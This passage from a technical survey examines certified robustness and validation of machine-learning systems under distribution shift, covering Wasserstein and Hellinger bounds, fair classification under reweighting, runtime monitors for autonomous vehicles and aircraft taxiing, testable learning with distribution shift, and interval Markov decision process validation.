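The error rate has no finite Lipschitz constant L, because the error on an input jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between two answers. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) describes the problem as finding how much probability one can move onto misclassified inputs within the allowed distance. If every correctly classified image has a misclassified neighbor 0.1 away, an average movement of 0.01 is enough to turn a tenth of all images into errors.

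Kumar and colleagues get around this by randomizing the input. Before the network receives an image, their procedure changes its color, hue or brightness by a random amount. Two similar images then lead to nearly the same mix of randomized images, so the average accuracy cannot change abruptly even if the network does. If the random changes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a shift of Wasserstein size ε lowers accuracy by at most

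erf(ε / (2√2 · σ))

where erf is the error function from statistics. A shift of a tenth of σ costs at most 4 percentage points, and a shift of half of σ at most 20. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the certified accuracy was often higher than the accuracy an unprotected model achieved under random shifts.

This comes close to the "semantic" robustness that Wing wanted. But Kumar and colleagues measure the distance between two images by the settings of a chosen transformation, and the distance is infinite if the transformation cannot turn one image into the other. A certificate for color shifts therefore does not cover an added reflective strip. Whoever picks the transformation is still describing what may happen in the world, though more briefly than with a full environment model.

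### Keeping a classifier fair on other populations

*Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (Mandal, Deng and colleagues, 2020), which Wing co-wrote, develops a guarantee of this kind for fairness. It begins with a classifier that an existing method produced from the COMPAS data on repeat offending. The classifier's rates of favorable decisions for the two racial groups differed by at most 0.02. Mandal and colleagues then gave some defendants more weight and others less, keeping the distribution of each individual feature almost the same, and the difference rose to at least 0.2.

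Their uncertainty set contains every distribution that one can make by reweighting the n training examples. For weights w, the unfairness of a classifier h is the largest difference between two groups' weighted acceptance rates. They look for the classifier that solves

min over h of max over w of ℓ(h, w), with unfairness at most ε for every w

where ℓ(h, w) is the weighted loss.

Mandal and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a learner, who picks classifiers, and an adversary, who picks weights for the examples. In each round, the adversary puts more weight on the examples that the current classifier gets wrong, and the learner picks a classifier that does well under those weights and is fair under every weighting the adversary could choose. Finding such a classifier takes a second game inside the first, in which the adversary solves a series of linear programs to find the weights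 with the greatest unfairness, and the learner adjusts. The final classifier picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds. They prove that it comes close to the best solution after enough rounds.

The experiments used logistic regression on four datasets of about 2,000 examples each, covering income, crime in communities, bar exam results and COMPAS. On most of the datasets, the method's unfairness rose more slowly than that of three existing fair classifiers as the allowed reweighting grew. This robustness reduced accuracy on the original distribution by at most 5–10%.

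The experiments support a weaker claim than the theorem. Only a classifier that gives everybody nearly the same chance can be fair under all reweightings, because some of them produce extremely lopsided populations. The same is true of parity on every conceivable population. In the tests, each example's weight could change only by a limited fraction, and the groups kept their relative sizes. The inner game also ran for 5 or 10 rounds, whereas the theorem uses a number proportional to n/ε². The results are therefore good evidence, but not proof, of fairness under moderate reweighting.

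Reweighting the data also cannot account for people unlike anyone in it. A recruiting tool may be fair under every reweighting of past applicants but unfair to people with a kind of degree that none of those applicants had. Mandal and colleagues left for future work sets of distributions based on Wasserstein distance, which could include such people.

### Who supplies the radius?

All of these guarantees hold for a given radius. Gokavarapu and colleagues allow the radius to be chosen by a designer or estimated from samples with a stated level of confidence.

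A designer can defend a radius most easily when it has physical units. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives an example. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a threshold that a chosen share of future errors should stay below. If a shift can change any error by at most η, one adds η to the threshold. Suppose that 95% of the braking network's distance errors are under 0.8 meters, and that engineers are confident a new windshield adds at most 0.2 meters to any error. The new threshold is 1 meter. Engineers can argue about whether 0.2 meters is enough, but few could say whether next winter's images lie within a Hellinger distance of 0.1.

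Estimating the distance requires data from the deployment, and is hard even with that data. Weber and colleagues called estimating Hellinger distance from samples largely an open problem. According to *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025), the Wasserstein distance between a sample of N points and the distribution it was drawn from shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the images in CIFAR-10 vary in only about 26 independent ways, although they have thousands of pixel values. Even with d = 26, halving the distance would take 67 million times as much data.

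Another option is to calibrate the radius on past data. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tries a range of radii and selects one by how often the certified loss covered the average loss on batches of data. The radius is then based on evidence rather than a guess, but past data include only shifts that have already happened, so the circularity Wing describes applies here too.

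There is also little reason to expect real shifts to be small. If developers train the braking network only in daylight and customers do 30% of their driving at night, the Hellinger distance is at least 0.4 and the certified error is above 50%. For a car that drives only at night, the certificate gives no useful bound on the error.

### How loose are the guarantees?

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, compared certified losses with actual results on shifted data. They trained digit classifiers on images rotated by 0° and 15° and tested them at larger angles. They also trained models on cartoons and sketches and tested them on photographs. For each test set, they measured the Wasserstein distance from the training data, using the network's internal features instead of pixels, and computed the worst possible loss at that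 distance. The table covers models trained with two methods, Wasserstein matching (WM) and G2DM, both designed to make features from different sources similar.

| Method and unseen data | Accuracy | Observed loss | Certified loss | Certified loss after robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WM, digits at 30° | 92.1% | 0.26 | 1.87 | 0.87 |
| WM, digits at 45° | 65.6% | 1.21 | 3.76 | 1.77 |
| G2DM, photographs | 89.6% | 0.45 | 11.23 | 8.29 |

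The loss is cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes and has no upper limit. A model that assigned equal probability to all seven classes of photographs would have a loss of 1.95, so a certified loss of 11.23 is not a useful guarantee for a model that was right nine times out of ten. The last column shows results from training directly against the worst case, at the strongest setting Mehra and colleagues list. This training brought the certified loss for digits much closer to the observed loss, but it lowered accuracy at 45° from 65.6% to 54.5%.

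Mehra and colleagues take the gap as a warning that benchmarks miss harmful distributions. They found that accuracy could vary from 75% to 90% on test sets at the same distance from the training data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) explains how this can happen in terms of total variation, another distance between distributions. A shift lowers accuracy if it moves probability onto inputs the model gets wrong, and raises it if it moves probability away from them. Shifts of equal size can therefore have opposite effects, and a bound based on size alone is rarely tight on benchmark data.

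Both readings are reasonable, and which one matters depends on what causes the shift. An attacker looks for inputs that the network gets wrong, so the worst case is a sensible forecast. It is a poorer forecast for changes in weather or fashion, which aren't chosen to cause errors. A car company that planned for the worst distribution at every distance might never be able to release a car.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) tightens the Wasserstein bounds by replacing the single number L with a curve that limits how much the loss can grow as an input moves farther. This gives a finite bound for some losses that have no Lipschitz constant, and it extends to attention and layer normalization, two standard parts of modern language models. The new certificate was tighter than the Lipschitz certificate in a regression test on real data, but it still needs a radius.

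Guarantees for language models themselves are available if they don't have to hold across an uncertainty set. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies models that grade the output of other models, but only for one distribution of prompts and one configuration of the model being graded. If either changes, the certificate no longer applies, and a new one requires labeled examples of the new data.

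## Checking the assumptions against data from the deployment

Environment models and uncertainty sets both describe data before anyone has seen it. If engineers can't trust any such description, they can instead prove that the property holds whenever the deployment meets some testable condition. They then test that condition on data from the deployment, and withdraw or weaken the guarantee if the test fails. They don't have to predict that pedestrians will wear reflective strips, as long as the test fails when the strips make the car unsafe. The test also avoids the circularity Wing described, because it uses data that did not shape the model or its specification.

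### Deriving the assumption from the system

*Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) starts from the system and a property P and looks for an assumption A about the environment that is sufficient for P, whereas engineers usually describe the environment first and then ask whether the system is safe in it. A should be as weak as possible, so that it excludes few environments in which the system would be safe. A program has to be able to check A quickly during operation, and A should fail well before P does, so that the system has time to react. Seshia and colleagues had earlier acknowledged that these requirements can conflict, and that engineers may then have to accept a stronger assumption.

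In Seshia's example, an automated car drives at 20 m/s past a line of five slow cars in the next lane, any of which may pull out. It needs 2 seconds and 40 meters to stop, and it passes about 1 meter to the side of them. Only the two nearest cars are within its braking distance. Seshia calculates that it can avoid a collision if the first moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the second at less than 0.5 m/s, whatever the other three do. The automated car measures these speeds with lidar and repeats the check every few milliseconds.

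The assumption excludes cars that pull out too late for anyone to brake, which a worst-case model would include. The automated car can detect when a car does this, but it may detect it too late, because a driver who swerves suddenly breaks the assumption only an instant before the collision.

Seshia therefore describes an algorithm that gives at least T steps of warning. It treats the environment as an opponent, builds a graph of all the ways this opponent can force a violation, and cuts the graph at least T steps before any violation. The moves to watch for are those that cross the cut. In a small example, where one car has to keep another in view, the algorithm found three such moves and could warn the human driver one step ahead. The algorithm needs a road divided into discrete positions and is hard to scale to large problems.

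The property also has to refer to things the car can sense. Seshia replaces "the car never hits anything" with a requirement about the objects its sensors detect over the next few seconds. This is adequate only if the sensors detect everything relevant, because a pedestrian they miss violates neither the assumption about the environment nor the restated property. Seshia assumes a perfect lidar in the example, and he considers sensors easier to model than environments because there are far fewer kinds of them.

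### Monitoring a network's output

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives an assumption about a perception network without analyzing the network. The case study is an experimental system that steers an airplane along a taxiway. A 24-layer network uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the center line and the angle of its heading. A controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 meters of the center line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

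They compute the assumption from models of the controller and the plane's motion:

1. Check that the plane is safe when every estimate is correct. This finds faults that have nothing to do with perception, and here there were none.
2. Let the network output anything, and find every way for the plane to leave the taxiway or turn too far.
3. Work backward from these violations to the last output that could have prevented each one.
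4. Hide the plane's true position, which the monitor will not know. If a sequence of outputs could lead to a violation from any position consistent with it, count the sequence as unsafe.

The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption that a monitor can check from the network's output alone. Suppose the plane is on the center line and the network's estimate makes the controller turn right. The next estimate must then make the controller turn left, because going straight would take the plane off the taxiway and another right turn would exceed the permitted angle. If the next estimate leads to any other action, the monitor aborts.

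With three zones for distance and three for heading, the controller and the motion together have 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 distance zones, the numbers are 92,709 and 301, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop. Păsăreanu and colleagues also compute a version that includes the plane's true position, which gives requirements for training and testing the network. Under these requirements, harmless errors do not count as failures. For example, if the plane is on the right and heading right, the network may report any of three combinations, since all of them lead to a left turn.

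The approach needs no perception surrogate and covers every kind of weather, because the proof allows for any output from the network. It still depends on the models of the controller and the motion, and the monitor may abort often. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's errors on 11,108 images, and in the model they list, the network misclassifies a plane in the left zone as being in the middle zone 68.1% of the time. Over long runs, the probability of an abort approached 1 for both of the networks they compared, though more slowly for the more accurate one.

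The monitor can compute where the plane might be from its starting position and the commands that followed. It has no such information about a pedestrian. A braking network that misses someone in reflective strips gives the same output as it would on an empty road, so a monitor that checks only this output could catch the error only by rejecting every "no obstacle" output. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that for some systems no assumption about the output alone is sufficient.

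### Accepting or rejecting a batch of data

A car company may have plenty of footage from a new city that nobody has labeled. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study what an algorithm can guarantee with labeled training data and unlabeled deployment data. The algorithm either rejects the deployment data or accepts it and outputs a classifier. It has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

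- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the classifier's error rate in the deployment is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the deployment inputs follow the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

Completeness rules out an algorithm that is always sound because it rejects everything. This basic version assumes that some classifier in the class under study correctly labels all the training and deployment data. The definition assumes nothing else about the deployment data and doesn't require choosing a radius.

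Their most general method compares moments, which are averages of products of the input variables, such as x₁, x₁² or x₁x₂. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that they are independent in training but always equal in the deployment. The averages of x₁ and x₂ are 0 in both cases, but the average of x₁x₂ is 0 in training and 1 in the deployment, so the algorithm rejects. If all the moments up to degree 2k nearly match, the algorithm fits a polynomial p of degree k to the training labels, which are 1 or −1, and classifies each input by the sign of p.

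To see why this is sound, let f be the correct classifier. The method works for classes in which every f lies between two polynomials of degree k, with p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every input x, that are close together on the training distribution. For any distribution,

E[(p − f)²] ≤ 2 · E[(p − p_down)²] + 2 · E[(p_up − p_down)²]

Both terms on the right are averages of polynomials of degree at most 2k, so they depend only on the moments the algorithm compared. They are small in training because p fits f well and the two outer polynomials are close together, so they must be small in the deployment too. Wherever the sign of p is wrong, (p − f)² is at least 1, so the left side is an upper bound on the error rate.

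The algorithm compares only the features that matter to the classifiers in question, so it avoids measuring the distance between two whole distributions, which takes exponentially many samples. Even so, a 32-by-32-pixel grayscale image has about 46 billion moments up to degree 4.

For some classes, no method is efficient. One is the class of monotone functions, where changing an input variable from −1 to 1 can change the answer from "no" to "yes" but never from "yes" to "no". Klivans and colleagues prove that any such algorithm needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or deployment examples for monotone functions of d variables, once d is large enough. For d = 1,000, that expression is about a trillion. The same bound holds for convex sets.

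Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extend the approach to neural networks that output a number, such as a distance. Their algorithm builds a set of features from the training and deployment inputs and checks that these features vary in the same way in both. For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, the running time is polynomial if the training inputs are bounded and meet a technical condition. For a broader class of deep networks, the exponent in the running time grows with the number of neurons in the first layer and doubles with each added layer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also assume that the right answers in the deployment are not too extreme, and prove that some such limit is necessary.

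These algorithms produce models by a form of polynomial regression and certify only those models. A company could not use them to certify a perception network it has already trained in the usual way.

The theory also needs assumptions about the training data. According to *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the problem is believed to be intractable without them, even for halfspaces, the classifiers that divide the inputs with a flat boundary. The paper also shows that an algorithm can learn halfspaces efficiently, with no assumptions about either distribution, if it can first ask for the correct answers to inputs it chooses. Developers can test assumptions about training data before deployment, which makes them easier to defend than assumptions about unseen data.

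### When the right answers change

Suppose a company changes what it wants from new employees while the same kinds of people keep applying. A recruiting tool trained on past decisions will now make mistakes, but no test of the applications alone can detect the change.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove this with two cases. In the first, the deployment has the same inputs and the same right answers as the training data, so the algorithm has to accept and output an accurate classifier. In the second, the inputs are the same but every answer is reversed. The algorithm receives exactly the same data as before, so it accepts again, and its classifier is now wrong almost everywhere. They measure such changes by

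λ = min over f of (training error of f + deployment error of f)

where f ranges over the class of classifiers. λ is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. No algorithm can guarantee an error much below λ in general, and their moment-matching method guarantees 32λ + ε. If the answers change for a tenth of the applicants, λ is at least 0.1, and the guarantee is empty.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) tightens the guarantee to λ + ε. The method looks for a classifier whose rate of disagreement with each candidate f on the deployment inputs exceeds f's error rate on the training data by at most ε. The algorithm can check this condition without deployment labels. But Stavropoulos points out that λ remains unknown, because estimating it generally requires those labels.

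Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan reply that the reversed labels are a contrived case, in which the training data contain so little information about the deployment that no method could learn from them. Their reply is reasonable for road scenes, since a pedestrian is a pedestrian in any city. It is less convincing for hiring or lending, where the right answers depend on policies and economic conditions. In those fields, the company can label a random sample of new cases. With 1,000 labels, the measured error rate of a fixed classifier is within about 4 percentage points of the true rate, with 95% confidence.

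### Accepting harmless shifts

Completeness guarantees acceptance only when the training and deployment input distributions are identical. In practice they never are, and moment matching can reject a whole deployment over a tiny difference that would not affect accuracy. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, give the first efficient algorithms that accept moderate shifts, up to a total variation distance proportional to ε. They replace moment matching with the requirement that no squared low-degree polynomial has a much larger average in deployment than in training. If one does, the algorithm removes the inputs on which it is very large, nearly all of which are outliers. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a tolerant test under a weaker condition on the approximating polynomials.

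Goel and colleagues also give algorithms that reject single inputs instead of the whole batch. The classifier declines to answer on at most a share ε of the training distribution and misclassifies at most a share ε of the deployment inputs. The share of deployment inputs it declines is at most the total variation distance plus ε. If 30% of driving moves from day to night, such a classifier would decline at most 30% of the images plus ε. The Hellinger certificate for the same shift allowed an error rate above 50%. These results cover halfspaces, decision trees and similar classes under standard training distributions, but not image networks.

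### Validating a model in a new environment

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, combine an explicit model with a check on new data. Their model is an interval Markov decision process, a convex Markov decision process whose probability ranges come from data. The method has three steps:

1. **Abstraction.** They divide the system's states into cells, record how often the perception network gives each estimate in each cell, and put a confidence interval around each frequency.
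2. **Verification.** A model checker picks the worst probabilities that the intervals allow, and the worst next state wherever the cells leave it open. It then computes the lowest probability that a run satisfies P.
3. **Validation.** They collect runs in the new environment and calculate, for each cell, how likely it is that the new probabilities lie inside the old intervals.

The validation is Bayesian and starts with a count of 1 for every possible estimate, so all probability distributions over the estimates are equally likely at first. It then adds the counts from the new runs, so an estimate that occurs 11 times in a cell ends up with a count of 12. A program draws many distributions that fit these counts, and the cell's confidence is the share of them that lies inside the intervals. This confidence falls gradually as the new data depart from the model, whereas a conventional hypothesis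 test would only detect a difference between the environments.

| Quantity | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − α | Confidence that the intervals contain the true probabilities in the original environment | Training runs |
| 1 − β | Lowest probability that a run satisfies P | Model checker |
| 1 − γ | Confidence that the intervals also contain the probabilities in the new environment | Validation runs |

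The guarantee nests one probability inside another. With confidence 1 − α, at least a share 1 − β of runs in the original environment satisfies P. The same bound holds in the new environment with confidence 1 − γ. A smaller α widens the intervals, so a new environment is more likely to fit inside them, but it also makes the model checker's worst case worse, which lowers 1 − β.

The overall γ depends on how one combines the cells' confidence values. Peper and colleagues state that their theorem covers their most conservative method, which takes the lowest confidence of any cell. They recommend the median instead, because cells with little data can have very low confidence even when the model fits well. But the median can be high even if nearly half the cells have a confidence of zero, and for a braking car these might be all the cells close to the obstacle.

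Even the lowest confidence may be too high, since the theorem requires every cell to fit at once. If 576 cells each fit with 99% confidence, independently, the probability that they all fit is 0.3%. There is a similar problem with α, because the published algorithm divides it among the estimates within a cell but not among the cells.

Peper and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that walks to a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. In four unshifted environments, the median confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. The model checker guaranteed success in at least 58% of runs, and every run succeeded. In ten shifted environments, where a constant error in the estimates reduced the success rate to between 2.5% and 50.5%, the confidence was zero. The confidence therefore separated the two groups perfectly, but Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they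 could not say whether these fell outside the model. The guarantee also depended heavily on cell size. In a separate comparison, the lowest success probability was 0.036 with cells 1 unit wide and 0.9998 with cells half as wide.

The second test used Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which a weak car must build momentum between two hills to reach the top of one. A network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, and the controller also receives the true speed. Peper and colleagues collected 100 images in each of 1,008 cells. They report that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps with a probability of at least 0.9991 from two starting states. In both, the car starts only a few steps from the goal and close to top speed, so the results give little evidence about whether it can climb the hill from the valley.

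The paper then validates the model on 50 new runs with the same level of image noise as in training. These runs show the same trade-off between safety and confidence. The paper illustrates how stronger noise affects the position estimates but reports no validation of the mountain car under stronger noise. Therefore, only the waypoint experiment tests whether the method detects a shift.

### What to do after a rejection

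Validation data must come from the new environment, where the system does not yet have a guarantee. The method of Peper and colleagues also requires the true state at every step, which is easy to get in a simulator but expensive on a road. A company can collect such data with a human driver in control, or on a closed track that resembles the new roads. If the test fails, the company does not deploy the cars, which is safe but may be costly.

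A test before deployment does not cover later changes. The company could repeat it every week, but cars might drive for days on changed data before the next test. Repeated tests also make false results more likely. With δ = 0.01 and 52 independent tests a year, the probability of at least one unnecessary rejection can be as high as 41%. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan show how to reduce δ by repeating the procedure on more data.

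Monitors that run during operation can react immediately, but this helps only if a safe action is still available. A taxiing airplane can usually stop, but a car moving at 20 m/s cannot stop in time if a danger is detected only one second ahead, and a human driver may need longer than that just to take over. Seshia proposes a degraded mode in which the system guarantees less. A car could, for example, slow down as soon as an assumption looks doubtful, since halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter.
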